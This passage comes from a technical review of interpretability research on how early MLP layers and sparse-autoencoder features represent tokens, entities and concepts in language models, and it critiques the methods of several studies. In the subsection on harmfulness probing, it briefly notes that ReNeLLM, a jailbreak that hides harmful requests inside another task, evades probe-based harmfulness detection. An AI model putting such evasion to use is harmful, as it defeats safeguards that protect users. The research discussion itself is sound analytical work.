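
The two remaining models are relatives of Qwen2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the filter. This shows that the neurons survive further training, but it isn't an independent replication because the tuned model shares most of what it learned with the original. Qwen3-8B also had early candidates, with weaker causal effects. The Obama and Trump test was noisy in that model, so Yona and colleagues reported a London and Paris test that separated more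 cleanly. Because they chose this example after seeing the results, it illustrates the effect but is a poor guide to how common the effect is.

No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### An entity or a name?

A neuron that strongly affects recall about Madrid might represent the city or only respond to the word "Madrid". *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties that separate these possibilities: an entity can have several names, and a name can belong to several entities, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle. A neuron for an entity should respond to all of its names and ignore other entities that share one of them.

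Yona and colleagues mostly tested the first property. They repeated the search with misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama", with "FBI" and its full form, and with "Paris" in several languages and scripts. Most of the Obama variants shared a top neuron, as did the two forms of "FBI" and the versions of "Paris". In the four models from other families, the top neuron stayed the same in only 30–50% of such tests.

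The Obama and Paris results are weaker evidence than the FBI result. Misspelling "Barack" doesn't change the last word, "Obama", and "Paris" has the same spelling in several languages. The full form of "FBI", however, ends in "Investigation", which is neither spelled like "FBI" nor specific to it. A neuron in layer 2 responds to both forms, so it must be receiving information about the earlier words of the phrase.

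The paper's list of neurons provides an unplanned test of the second property. In four pairs of entities on the list, both names end in the same word. Three of those pairs share a neuron, and no other entities on the list do.

| Observation | If the neuron stands for the entity | If it responds to the last word |
|---|---|---|
| "FBI" and its full form share a neuron | Expected | Unexpected |
| "Paris" keeps its neuron in other scripts | Expected | Unexpected, unless the embeddings are already similar |
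| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron | Unexpected, since one is a city and the other a football club | Expected |
| Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron | Unexpected, since one is a city and the other a person | Expected |
| Japan and Empire of Japan share a neuron | Expected if they count as one country | Expected |
| Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons | Expected | Unexpected |
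| "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" have different neurons | Somewhat unexpected | Expected |

A compromise fits better than either reading alone. On this view, these neurons recognise familiar names from the last token and sometimes the words just before it. "New Mexico" is a fixed phrase with its own meaning, so it has a separate neuron, in layer 4 rather than layer 1, where the "Mexico" neuron is. "Atlético de Madrid" still contains the city's name, so a neuron that detects "Madrid" fires on both the club and the city. This is much what one would expect from detokenization. The match across scripts may come from the embeddings, since a layer-1 neuron receives little other information, and training could easily give translations of the same name similar embeddings.

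If the Madrid neuron only recognises the city's name, the model should need another neuron to identify the club. The search found the Madrid neuron instead, which may count against the compromise. But the search returns only the highest-scoring neuron, and with two prompts per entity, a neuron for the club could easily have come second.

Film and television titles raise a similar problem. "Cars", "Seven", "Up" and "Rent" all have trustworthy cells, but a prompt like "The origin of Cars" doesn't indicate that the subject is a film. The search may well have found a neuron for the capitalised word rather than the film. Reversing that neuron would still damage the model's answers about the film, because the question contains the word, and a control entity with an unrelated name wouldn't reveal the mistake. One could test for this by reversing the "Cars" neuron and asking about ordinary cars,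 or by reversing the Madrid neuron and asking who Atlético's rivals are.

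## What happens when features tied to one token are deleted at different depths?

It is often unclear what ablating a neuron should do, because a neuron that represents the city of Madrid is hard to distinguish from one that fires on the word "Madrid". Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, avoided this problem by studying SAE latents tied to one vocabulary item and its variants, which they call single-token features. Deleting a feature tied to "penguin" should affect "penguin", which is easy to check. They drew on 3.9 million latents from public SAEs for six models and ran ablations at nearly every layer in five of them.

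All of these SAEs read the residual stream, so deleting a latent removes part of the stream regardless of which component wrote it. The results are therefore evidence about early layers in general, and only indirect evidence about early MLPs.

### Finding the features

Cho and colleagues used two detection methods. The activation method looks at the 20 tokens on which a latent fires most strongly. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, the gap ratio is

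$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

and the lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that go to the most common token, counting variants such as "Triangle" and "triangles" together. A latent qualifies if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its token is a complete word. The GPT-2 Small feature for "triangle", for example, has a gap ratio of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91. Cho and colleagues call these thresholds conservative, but the gap threshold isn't. In their own model of random activations, one latent in a hundred would exceed 0.77, so many more would exceed 0.3.

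Without using activations, the alignment method compares the direction a latent writes, $d_i$, with the embedding of every vocabulary item and takes the most similar item as the latent's target token. It then computes a gap ratio from the two highest cosine similarities. A latent qualifies if its gap ratio is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest similarity is above 0.2. Cho and colleagues used this method for the ablations because the activation method found almost no latents tied to one token in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1-8B.

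The drawback of the alignment method is that it selects latents by what they write rather than by when they fire. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, it selected a latent for the token "al" whose automatic description is "the word et". The latent apparently fires on "et" and helps the model predict "al", so it represents a predicted token rather than one in the text. On Llama, Cho and colleagues confirmed only that each of the 2,872 features fired on its target token at least once in 4,096 passages, which is a weak test.

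### Layer 0 of GPT-2 Small

According to the activation method, GPT-2 Small has 364 single-token features, and 331 of them (91%) are in layer 0. This is largely to be expected, because the layer-0 SAE reads the residual stream before the first attention layer and the first MLP, as the configuration on Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page shows. Its input contains only the token's embedding and position, so its latents can't respond to anything else.

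How many such features appear in later layers depends on how strict the test is. Cho and colleagues count only one in layer 8, although Dooms and Wilhelm had estimated that 35–45% of the latents in the same family of SAEs mostly reconstruct common single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm also ran individual tokens through the model without context and found that they activated 76% of the layer-8 latents. For 39% of those latents, this test correctly predicted which token would activate the latent most.

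The change from layer 0 to layer 1 is more relevant to MLPs, because only the first attention layer and the first MLP lie between the two SAEs. Cho and colleagues compared the 50 main dimensions of SAE dictionaries from adjacent layers on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). GPT-2 Small scored 0.26 for layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 for later pairs. This fits the idea that the first layer rewrites the embedding, though the comparison can't separate the MLP's contribution from attention's. Gemma-2-2B has no comparable break, since its overlap starts at 0.23 and is still only 0.34 to 0.42 over the next four transitions.

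Gemma-2-2B's single-token features also look evenly spread across layers, with only 3% in layer 0. However, these counts come from the alignment method, whose top-1% rule prevents any layer from having many more features than the others. The GPT-2 and Gemma counts therefore can't show whether the two models differ.

### The effect on the token's own logit

To delete latent $i$, Cho and colleagues subtracted $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the stream wherever the latent was active and let the remaining layers run. They measured

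$$\Delta = z_{\text{ablated}}(t) - z_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

where $z(t)$ is the final logit of the latent's target token, averaged over the positions where the latent fired. They compared each feature with random latents from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of the feature's own.

In 178 of 208 statistical tests, the single-token features as a group lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. Each test covered one layer of one combination of model and SAE. Of the other 30 tests, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, where neither SAE family gave a significant result in layers 0 to 3.

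These tests establish the direction of the effect, but it is usually tiny. The median drop was between 0.002 and 0.027 logits in six of the seven combinations, and 0.37 in the other, Llama. A drop of 0.002 multiplies the token's odds against any other token by 0.998. Averages are higher because some features have large effects. Across all six models, deleting a feature for a number or digit lowered the logit by 0.52 on average. For content nouns such as "penguin", the average was 0.063, and only 13% of features changed the logit by more than 0.1.

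The random controls are also a weak baseline. SAE latents are rarely active, so a random one is probably inactive where the "penguin" feature fires, and deleting an inactive latent has no effect. The median effect of the controls was zero to five decimal places in two of the seven combinations.

Cho and colleagues ran a better comparison with latents whose directions resembled the target token's embedding as closely as possible. Deleting the single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more in eight of the nine layers tested, so resemblance to the embedding doesn't fully explain their effect. Close matches were scarce, though, and in layer 1 of Llama the comparison latents were typically much less similar to the embedding than the single-token features were. Deleting them still lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, so more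 than two thirds of the effect in that layer evidently doesn't require a single-token feature.

A more basic problem is that logits are scores for the next token. If a feature fires on "penguin", $\Delta$ measures how deleting the feature changes the score for a second "penguin" immediately after the first. That has little to do with whether the model still represents what the text is about.

### Damage to the output and disturbance of later layers

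After a deletion, Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens at each later layer and added up the changes for the target token. The table compares deletions in the first and last quarters of the layers.

| Model and SAE | Change in final logit, early | Change in final logit, late | Disturbance of later layers, early | Disturbance of later layers, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
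| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

In Gemma-2-2B, late deletions did 13 to 30 times as much damage to the final logit as early ones. In Gemma-3-1B, they did 3 to 4 times as much. Early deletions disturbed the later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ones did. The disturbance figures are far too large to be logits, so they are presumably numbers of places in a ranking of Gemma's roughly 256,000 vocabulary items.

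In the Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK row, an early deletion changes the final logit by only 0.006, but it shifts the token's logit-lens rank by a total of 64,000 places across later layers, or nearly 3,000 for each of the 22 or so layers that follow. To see why, suppose the current token is "penguin". The early stream still resembles the token's embedding, and Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the logit lens ranks "penguin" near the top. Deleting the feature can push it down thousands of places in the layers that follow. By the last layer, the model has turned the stream into a prediction of the next word. "Penguin" is unlikely to follow "penguin" even without the deletion, so its final logit hardly changes.

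Neither number measures whether the model lost the concept. The relevant measure is how much more strongly the model predicts "fish" than "hay" after "Anna feeds the penguins some". That difference could shrink sharply while the logit of "penguin" stays the same. It could also remain after a large disturbance if later layers can still identify the bird from the rest of the residual stream or from other words.

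Deleting a late feature can affect only the few layers after it, and the feature's vector goes almost straight to the output. Some late features probably resemble the latent that fires on "et" and predicts "al". If so, comparing deletions at different depths partly compares features that represent the current word with features that predict the next one.

The disturbance figures are also biased toward early layers because they are totals over all later layers. A latent in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so a deletion that disturbed every later layer equally would score seven to nine times higher if it came early. Only the 16-fold difference in the first row clearly exceeds that.

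Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provide evidence without this weakness. They skipped whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B, one at a time, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

Here $c_l$ is the vector that layer $l$ normally adds to the stream, and $\bar c_l$ is the vector it adds after an earlier layer is skipped. The measure applies to one later layer at a time, so skipping an early layer doesn't score higher just because more layers follow it. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later contributions much more than skipping one in the second half, although layers in both halves were about equally important for the output.

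They also skipped layers only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had barely any effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. This is closer to the test a bottleneck claim needs, since "penguins" has to influence the words that follow it. But the main results come from ten maths problems and record the largest change found on any of them. Skipping a whole layer also removes far more than one feature.

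Output damage doesn't always rise with depth either. In Gemma-2-9B, deletions in the last ten layers did about six times as much damage on average as those in the first ten. In Llama 3.1-8B, damage peaked in layer 1, and averaged 0.76 logits over the first eight layers and 0.32 over the last eight.

### Differences between SAE families

Llama also stood out in a test that Cho and colleagues call recovery. After deleting a feature, they applied the logit lens at the same layer and checked whether the target token's rank was still within twice its previous value, counting ranks better than fifth as fifth. With LlamaScope, 98% of the features in Llama 3.1-8B and 96% of those in DeepSeek-R1-8B, which is built on Llama, passed. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, 62–71% passed, except with GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B, where 91% did. In the one layer of GPT-2 Small that they tested, 27% passed.

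"Recovery" is a misleading name, because no later layer has run by this point to repair the damage. A high score means the token keeps its rank without the feature, perhaps because other latents write in similar directions. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope's features are "locally redundant".

The paper attributes this to the SAE family, but the models may be the cause, because it applied LlamaScope only to Llama-based models and the other families only to Gemma and GPT-2. Unlike Gemma and GPT-2, Llama 3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the logit lens may rank the current token low in early layers even before the ablation. A token in 70,000th place can't fall to 140,000th in a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it would pass regardless of the ablation's effect. Calling LlamaScope's features on Llama redundant is also odd, because deleting them caused the largest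 median drop in the final logit.

The comparison also depends on how single-token features are detected. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that they are about 46 times more common in GemmaScope than in LlamaScope and links this to the SAEs' training objectives. But with the alignment method, they make up 0.55% of the latents for Gemma-2-9B and 0.27% for Llama, a twofold difference. The top-1% rule limits how large that difference can get, but most of the 46-fold gap evidently depends on the activation method.

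The families differ in how they limit the number of active latents. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes training with TopK, which keeps only the $K$ strongest latents at each token, then switching after training to JumpReLU, a fixed threshold that each latent must exceed independently. GemmaScope used JumpReLU both during and after training. BatchTopK selects the strongest latent activations across a whole batch of tokens.

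To separate the SAE's effect from the model's, Cho and colleagues compared two SAEs on the same Gemma model, using only tokens for which both had a feature.

| SAEs compared | Measure | Result for the SAE named first | Result for the SAE named second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and GemmaScope (627 pairs) | Loss of rank | 278 places | 196 places |
| BatchTopK and GemmaScope (627 pairs) | Disturbance of later layers | 15,537 | 8,554 |
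| BatchTopK and GemmaScope (627 pairs) | Share that keep their rank | 67.5% | 65.6% |
| TopK and JumpReLU (142 pairs, layer 1) | Loss of rank | 200 places | 311 places |

Competition between latents is associated with more damage in the BatchTopK comparison but less in the TopK comparison. The TopK comparison is better controlled, because both SAEs came from the same source and had the same width, but it covers only one layer of one model. The only token-matched test of the property that supposedly sets LlamaScope apart found no significant difference between BatchTopK and GemmaScope in the share of tokens that kept their rank.

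Cho and colleagues infer that the activation function can't be the whole explanation, which leaves the training data, dictionary width and other training details as other possible factors. They suggest, among other things, that deleting GemmaScope's features does less damage because each $d_i$ has length 1. But doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i(x)$ leaves the deleted vector $f_i(x)\,d_i$ unchanged, so the length matters only if it changes what the SAE learns.

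The effect of deleting a single-token feature also depends strongly on how many latents a TopK SAE may use per token. Cho and colleagues varied this limit, again in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. With a limit of 25, deleting a single-token feature lowered the logit by 0.152 on average. With limits of 50, 75 and 100, the drop was 0.094, 0.060 and 0.036. A likely reason is that one latent has to represent most of what distinguishes a token when the limit is low, while several latents can share it when the limit is higher. For JumpReLU SAEs, the drop stayed near 0.04 at every sparsity level tested. Deleting TopK features therefore lowered the logit more than deleting JumpReLU features at all but the highest limit, but JumpReLU deletions did more damage when Cho and colleagues measured rank.

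The choice of SAE affected the results less for some tokens than for others. For 93% of pairs involving code and mathematics tokens, such as "operatorname", BatchTopK and GemmaScope roughly agreed on how many later layers a deletion significantly disturbed, compared with 29% of pairs involving function words. Deleting the feature for "al" in layer 22 lowered the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

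### Necessity relative to a dictionary

In each of these comparisons, the model stays the same, but researchers subtract a different vector from its residual stream. Suppose the stream at "penguin" contains a component of size 10 that later layers use to identify the bird. One SAE might assign 8 of it to a single latent, while another might spread it evenly over five latents, 2 each. Deleting "the penguin feature" would then remove 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the feature could seem necessary in one SAE and redundant in the other.

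Even SAEs with the same training recipe may divide the stream differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the SAEs shared about 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did. Cho and colleagues compared published SAEs without training several versions of each, so some of the differences they found between families could come from individual training runs.

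Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested directly whether ablation results survive a change of seed, using models that process images. For each latent in one SAE, Li found the best-matching latent in another and deleted each separately. If $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

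where the sums run over a set of test images. Li counted a result as reproduced if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, a fairly generous limit that a matching latent with half the effect would just meet. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. So ablation results can carry over between SAEs, but one can't assume that they will. Two latents can even write in the same direction and still fail, because they fire in different parts of an image. Whether the rates are similar in language models is an open question.

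The effect of deleting a set of latents should depend less on how an SAE divides a concept than the effect of deleting a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that ablating selected latents together consistently reduced accuracy more than ablating matched random sets. According to the paper, however, a latent may fire reliably on one kind of prompt but affect different output tokens from one prompt to the next.

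In these experiments, "necessary" therefore means that the output depends on the particular vector a latent contributes. This is imperfect evidence for or against a bottleneck. If an SAE has a small budget, a large effect may occur because the SAE packs a widely distributed representation into one latent. A small effect may only mean that several latents share the concept, and deleting all of them could still remove it.

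## Do abstract concepts also pass through early MLPs?

How an SAE divides a concept affects groups of latents less than single latents, so groups are better for finding concepts that don't belong to any one token, such as the relation between a country and its capital. But research on abstract concepts rarely isolates early MLPs. Most of it covers the residual stream or whole layers, and some of it shows only where a concept can be decoded, not whether the model uses it there.

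### Countries and their capitals

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups of latents that represent a concept (such as China) or a relation (such as "capital city of"). They used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, with public SAEs that read the residual stream. A typical prompt gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ended with "The capital city of China is". They then found the groups, which they call components, in four steps:

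1. At each layer, keep every latent that is among the five strongest at any token of the prompt.
2. Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus.
4. Treat each set of latents that remain linked as one component.

Usually only two or three components had much effect on the answer. The table shows the model's top predictions and their probabilities after Deng and colleagues set a component's latents to zero.

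| Component removed | Capital of China | Capital of Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beijing 97%, "Be" 0.4% | Abuja 85%, Lagos 11% |
| The country | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% | "New" 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% |
| "Capital city" | "the" 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% | Lagos 17%, "the" 12%, Nigeria 7.1% |

Without the country component, the model still names capitals, but of other countries. Without the relation component, it tends to name the country or one of its cities. The pattern is this clear partly because Deng and colleagues chose the components for this task by looking for ablations that produced it.

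Their steering experiments are better evidence because the questions were worded differently. They set the component for the concept in the question to zero and raised the latents of another component by a fraction of their maximum activation. When they replaced China with Nigeria in this way and asked for China's main language, the model answered "English". The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the intended answer.

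| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translation of 11 words | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Changes to 8 verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

These rates are somewhat optimistic, since Deng and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest success rate for each task. For countries, success fell from 96% to 22% when they raised the latents by 25% of the maximum instead of 10%.

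The ablations were also fairly specific. Removing components for some countries and facts left the model's answers about the others intact but lowered its translation accuracy to 93%. Removing the verb components was much less specific, reducing accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

### Early countries and late relations

The two kinds of component are at different depths. Eight of the ten country components and all the components for words and verbs start in the first layer. Some country components, like China's, continue through nearly all the layers, while Nigeria's is concentrated in the early and middle ones. The components for country facts and target languages mostly lie in the last quarter to half of the network.

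One would expect features tied to a single token to start early, so the early start of the country components may not mean that concrete concepts pass through early layers and relations don't. "China" occurs only once in the prompt, so two latents that fire only there correlate perfectly, whether they detect the word or represent the country. A component can also represent something other than the concept attributed to it. When Deng and colleagues steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid", and they suspect that the component represents words beginning with "s".

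The late position of the relation components may also reflect how Deng and colleagues selected them. The word "capital" is as available to the first layer as "China", so an early MLP should be able to detect it. But they selected components by their effect on the answer, and the most direct effect may come from a late signal that a city name should come next. The steering failures are consistent with this. Such a signal works for capitals, currencies and languages, where the answers form a recognisable category, but not for antonyms, because almost any word can be an antonym of something. Steering towards synonyms, antonyms and past tenses never succeeded at the chosen strength. Steering towards capitalisation often made the model write capitalised phrases such as "The Word, The Word" instead of capitalising the verb.

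These experiments show that the model's answers depend causally on the components. The experiments don't show that a concept has to pass through the early part of its component, because Deng and colleagues intervened on all its layers together. They also compared whole components with the single most influential latent for each concept. On countries, the single latent achieved 83% success and the whole component 96%. They take the difference as evidence that populations of features represent concepts. The single latent's high success rate is at least as notable, but we don't know whether these latents are early, so we can't count them as evidence for an early bottleneck. When the researchers deleted a concept's latents one at a time, the effect showed no consistent trend with depth.

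A concept may also survive the removal of its component. After Deng and colleagues removed the "fish" component and steered towards other words, the model often produced translations of water-related words. For example, when asked to translate "fish" into Spanish while being steered towards "run", it gave a word for a river. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that some information about fish reached the output by another route.

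The only test that isolates MLPs used transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Ablating the transcoders' latents barely changed the model's answers. For some prompts, Deng and colleagues could remove essentially all the top latents without changing the output, and they found components with a causal effect for only seven of the 11 words. Steering from one target language to another succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 98% for the residual-stream SAEs. Deng and colleagues suspect that the transcoders failed to reproduce much of the relevant information in the MLP output. That may be true, but the residual stream also contains everything attention and the embedding contribute, so its SAEs would probably have an advantage even over perfect transcoders.

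### Where harmfulness becomes readable

Harmfulness is a harder test for early MLPs than relations are, because the text can name a relation but usually doesn't name harmfulness. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured where harmfulness becomes readable in 36 checkpoints (saved versions of models). The checkpoints were 18 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

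At every layer, they trained one linear probe on the attention output and another on the MLP output to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored each probe by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In all 36 checkpoints, the attention probes had a higher average AUC across layers than the MLP probes. The gap was widest in early layers and narrowed with depth. The MLP probes still did better than chance.

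A probe on an output doesn't show what that output adds to the residual stream. Weng and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the stream before and after each addition. If $x_\ell$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, $x_\ell^{\text{attn}}$ is the stream after attention and $x_{\ell+1}$ is the stream after the MLP, the gains in separability are

$$\delta_\ell^A = \mathrm{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}] - \mathrm{AUC}[x_\ell], \qquad \delta_\ell^M = \mathrm{AUC}[x_{\ell+1}] - \mathrm{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}]$$

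The gains from attention were positive and concentrated in early layers. Those from the MLPs stayed near zero or were slightly negative.

An MLP output can contain information about harmfulness without adding any to the stream, because the MLP computes its output from the stream at the same position. If the stream already separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the output can easily separate them too. For example, let $h$ be a number in the stream after attention that averages 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, with some overlap between the groups.

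| What the MLP adds | Probe on the MLP output | Effect on separability in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5h$ | As good as a probe on $h$ | None, because $1.5h$ ranks the requests in the same order |
| $-h$ | As good as a probe on $h$ | The MLP erases the distinction |
| Variation unrelated to harmfulness | Chance | None, or slightly worse if the probe has few examples to learn from |
| A non-linear combination of other cues | Better than chance | Separability may improve |

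Only the last row would give a clearly positive $\delta_\ell^M$. Even then, the MLP would only have rearranged information already at that position so that a linear probe could read it. Attention can bring in information from other positions, so the comparison between attention and MLPs is somewhat unequal.

The probe position adds to this imbalance. In the instruction-tuned models, Weng and colleagues probed the last token before the answer, which belongs to the chat template and is the same for every request. The residual stream at that position therefore starts out identical for harmful and harmless requests, and only attention can introduce a difference. If an early MLP did important processing at the word "poison" and later attention carried the result to the end of the prompt, the probes would show a gain from attention but none from that MLP.

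The results are still evidence against an early MLP bottleneck at the position where the answer begins, because the MLPs there add so little that is new. They don't show what early MLPs do at the words of the request, and they concern only decoding. Weng and colleagues did run interventions, but they measured the effect on the tendency to refuse rather than on the representation of harmfulness.

Harmful requests tend to use different words from harmless ones, so early attention could separate them by something like counting which words appear. One result suggests the probes depend partly on wording. ReNeLLM, an attack that disguises a harmful request inside another task, produced the lowest harmfulness scores of the attacks Weng and colleagues compared in three models.

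Harmfulness also doesn't seem to be most readable in the early layers, even though early attention adds the most. For each of eight instruction-tuned models, Weng and colleagues selected the run of layers where probes on attention outputs worked best. Every run started after the first quarter of the network. The earliest relative to depth was in Llama 3.1-8B, at layers 11 to 13 of 32, counting from zero.

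### Merging the tokens of a word or phrase

If a model finished combining words into meanings at some early layer, one could replace the separate tokens with the combined result from then on. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tried something similar in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* At a chosen layer, they merged the vectors for the tokens of a word, or of a phrase identified by a parser, into one vector, and the model continued with the shorter sequence.

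They tested models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: naming a word from its definition, giving a synonym and giving a more general term. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on the definition task fell when they averaged the vectors within each word, counting only questions that the models had answered correctly before the averaging.

| Model | Merging at 1% of depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
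|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |

There is no layer after which merging is harmless, except perhaps the last. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that composition is spread across the layers. They propose that training favors keeping the information in separate tokens and integrating it late, but they did not test this by changing the training.

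The evidence for gradual composition is weaker than the table suggests. An early merge can disrupt more layers than a late one, so some decline with depth would occur even if composition happened in one step. In Llama, much of the decline comes in the first quarter of the layers, which would also fit Kaplan and colleagues' finding that Llama 2-7B assembles word pieces into words in its early layers.

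The method of merging also has a large effect. When Aljaafari and colleagues kept only the vector at each word's last token, Llama 3-8B lost 95 points at 25% of depth, compared with 6 when they averaged the vectors instead. They interpret this as evidence that the last token summarizes a word poorly. But most words in English definitions are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so merging would leave them unchanged. A drop this large may have a technical cause, perhaps the loss of the vector at the first position, which models treat unusually.

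Control experiments by Aljaafari and colleagues support at least some early word-level composition. At 25% of depth, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large kept 92% accuracy when they merged the tokens within each word and 37% when they merged random groups of tokens. For Llama 3-3B, the figures were 69% and 39%. Losing the boundaries inside a word evidently harms accuracy much less than mixing unrelated tokens. In another control, they restored the sequence's original length by repeating each merged vector. This lowered GPT-2 Large's accuracy to 10%, even though the vectors contained the same information. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from the form of the intervention as well as from missing composition.

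Unlike a probe, this experiment tests causal use, since the answers depend on what later layers can do with the merged vectors. It provides little evidence about MLPs in particular, because merging changes the input to every later attention layer and MLP. Merging hurt performance more for phrases than for words, with sharp drops on synonyms and general terms. One would expect this if early layers assemble words and later layers do most of the processing of phrases.

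### Concepts that peak at several depths

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, reports that concepts commonly become readable in one part of a model, fade and become readable again. The study covers 35 models and seven concepts, including credibility, negation, causation and moral valence. Its sole author is an independent researcher, and its second version corrects and retracts some claims from the first.

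Henry gave each model sentences that express a concept and contrasting sentences that don't. At layer $l$, the separation between the two groups is

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the groups' average vectors, and the traces of $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the total variation within each group. The numerator grows when the groups move apart and the denominator grows when each group spreads out. A concept allocation zone is the stretch of layers around a peak of $S$, bounded by the low points on either side.

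On average, each concept had 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the order of events in time peaked in layer 4 and again in layer 12 of the model's 24 layers. Causation in GPT-2 XL had one zone that covered all 48 layers.

The average depends on a lenient definition of a peak. Two peaks count separately if the dip between them is at least 3% of the highest value of $S$, and Henry applied no significance test. $S$ can also peak for reasons that have little to do with the concept. A few directions account for most of the variation in a typical residual stream, so a change in those directions can raise or lower $S$ even if the distance between the groups stays the same. The claim that separability often has more than one peak is plausible, but the figure of 2.2 isn't very informative.

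Separation was generally close to zero in early layers. Some peaks do occur in the first two layers, mostly for concepts with strong cues in the vocabulary, and credibility is the clearest case. Henry suspects that these peaks reflect individual words, but a direct comparison with token embeddings did not confirm this.

The study mainly measures separability, which is a form of decoding. Henry also ablated concept directions in some models. In the Pythia example, this reduced the separation by 46.5% at the earlier peak and 77.5% at the later one. As in the work on Geometric Evolution Maps, Henry measured the separation between internal vectors, not changes in the model's answers. The study also did not distinguish what attention wrote to the residual stream from what the MLPs wrote.

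If the peaks are real, they make a single early bottleneck less likely for these concepts, though they don't rule it out. The later peak could be a processed copy of the earlier one, in which case removing the first would also remove the second. It could also come from new information that attention gathers from the rest of the sentence. Ablating the concept only at the first peak and then measuring the second would help distinguish these possibilities.

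### What an early MLP could carry

For each kind of concept discussed so far, the table shows what an early MLP can receive and whether one of its features could be a bottleneck.

| Concept | What an early MLP can receive | Could an early MLP feature be a bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|
| A word or name of one token | The token itself | Yes, if later layers can't use the embedding directly |
| A word or name of several tokens | The pieces, once attention has brought them together | Yes, though a block of MLPs is more likely than one neuron |
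| A dialect or subject area | A rough count of the preceding words | Possibly, but many positions would have similar information |
| A relation that the text names | The words for the relation | For recognising the words, yes; for applying the relation, probably not |
| A relation that only examples show | The separate examples, with little comparison between them | Unlikely |
| The harmfulness of a request | Suspicious words and a rough count of the others | For those cues, yes; for a judgement of the whole request, unlikely |

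"Unlikely" here is a judgement about what models learn, since the architecture doesn't rule out the alternative. By the seventh or eighth layer of a 32-layer model, several rounds of attention could have combined information from the whole prompt, so an MLP there could in principle compute something quite abstract. But an MLP in the first layer receives at most a weighted mixture of individual tokens.

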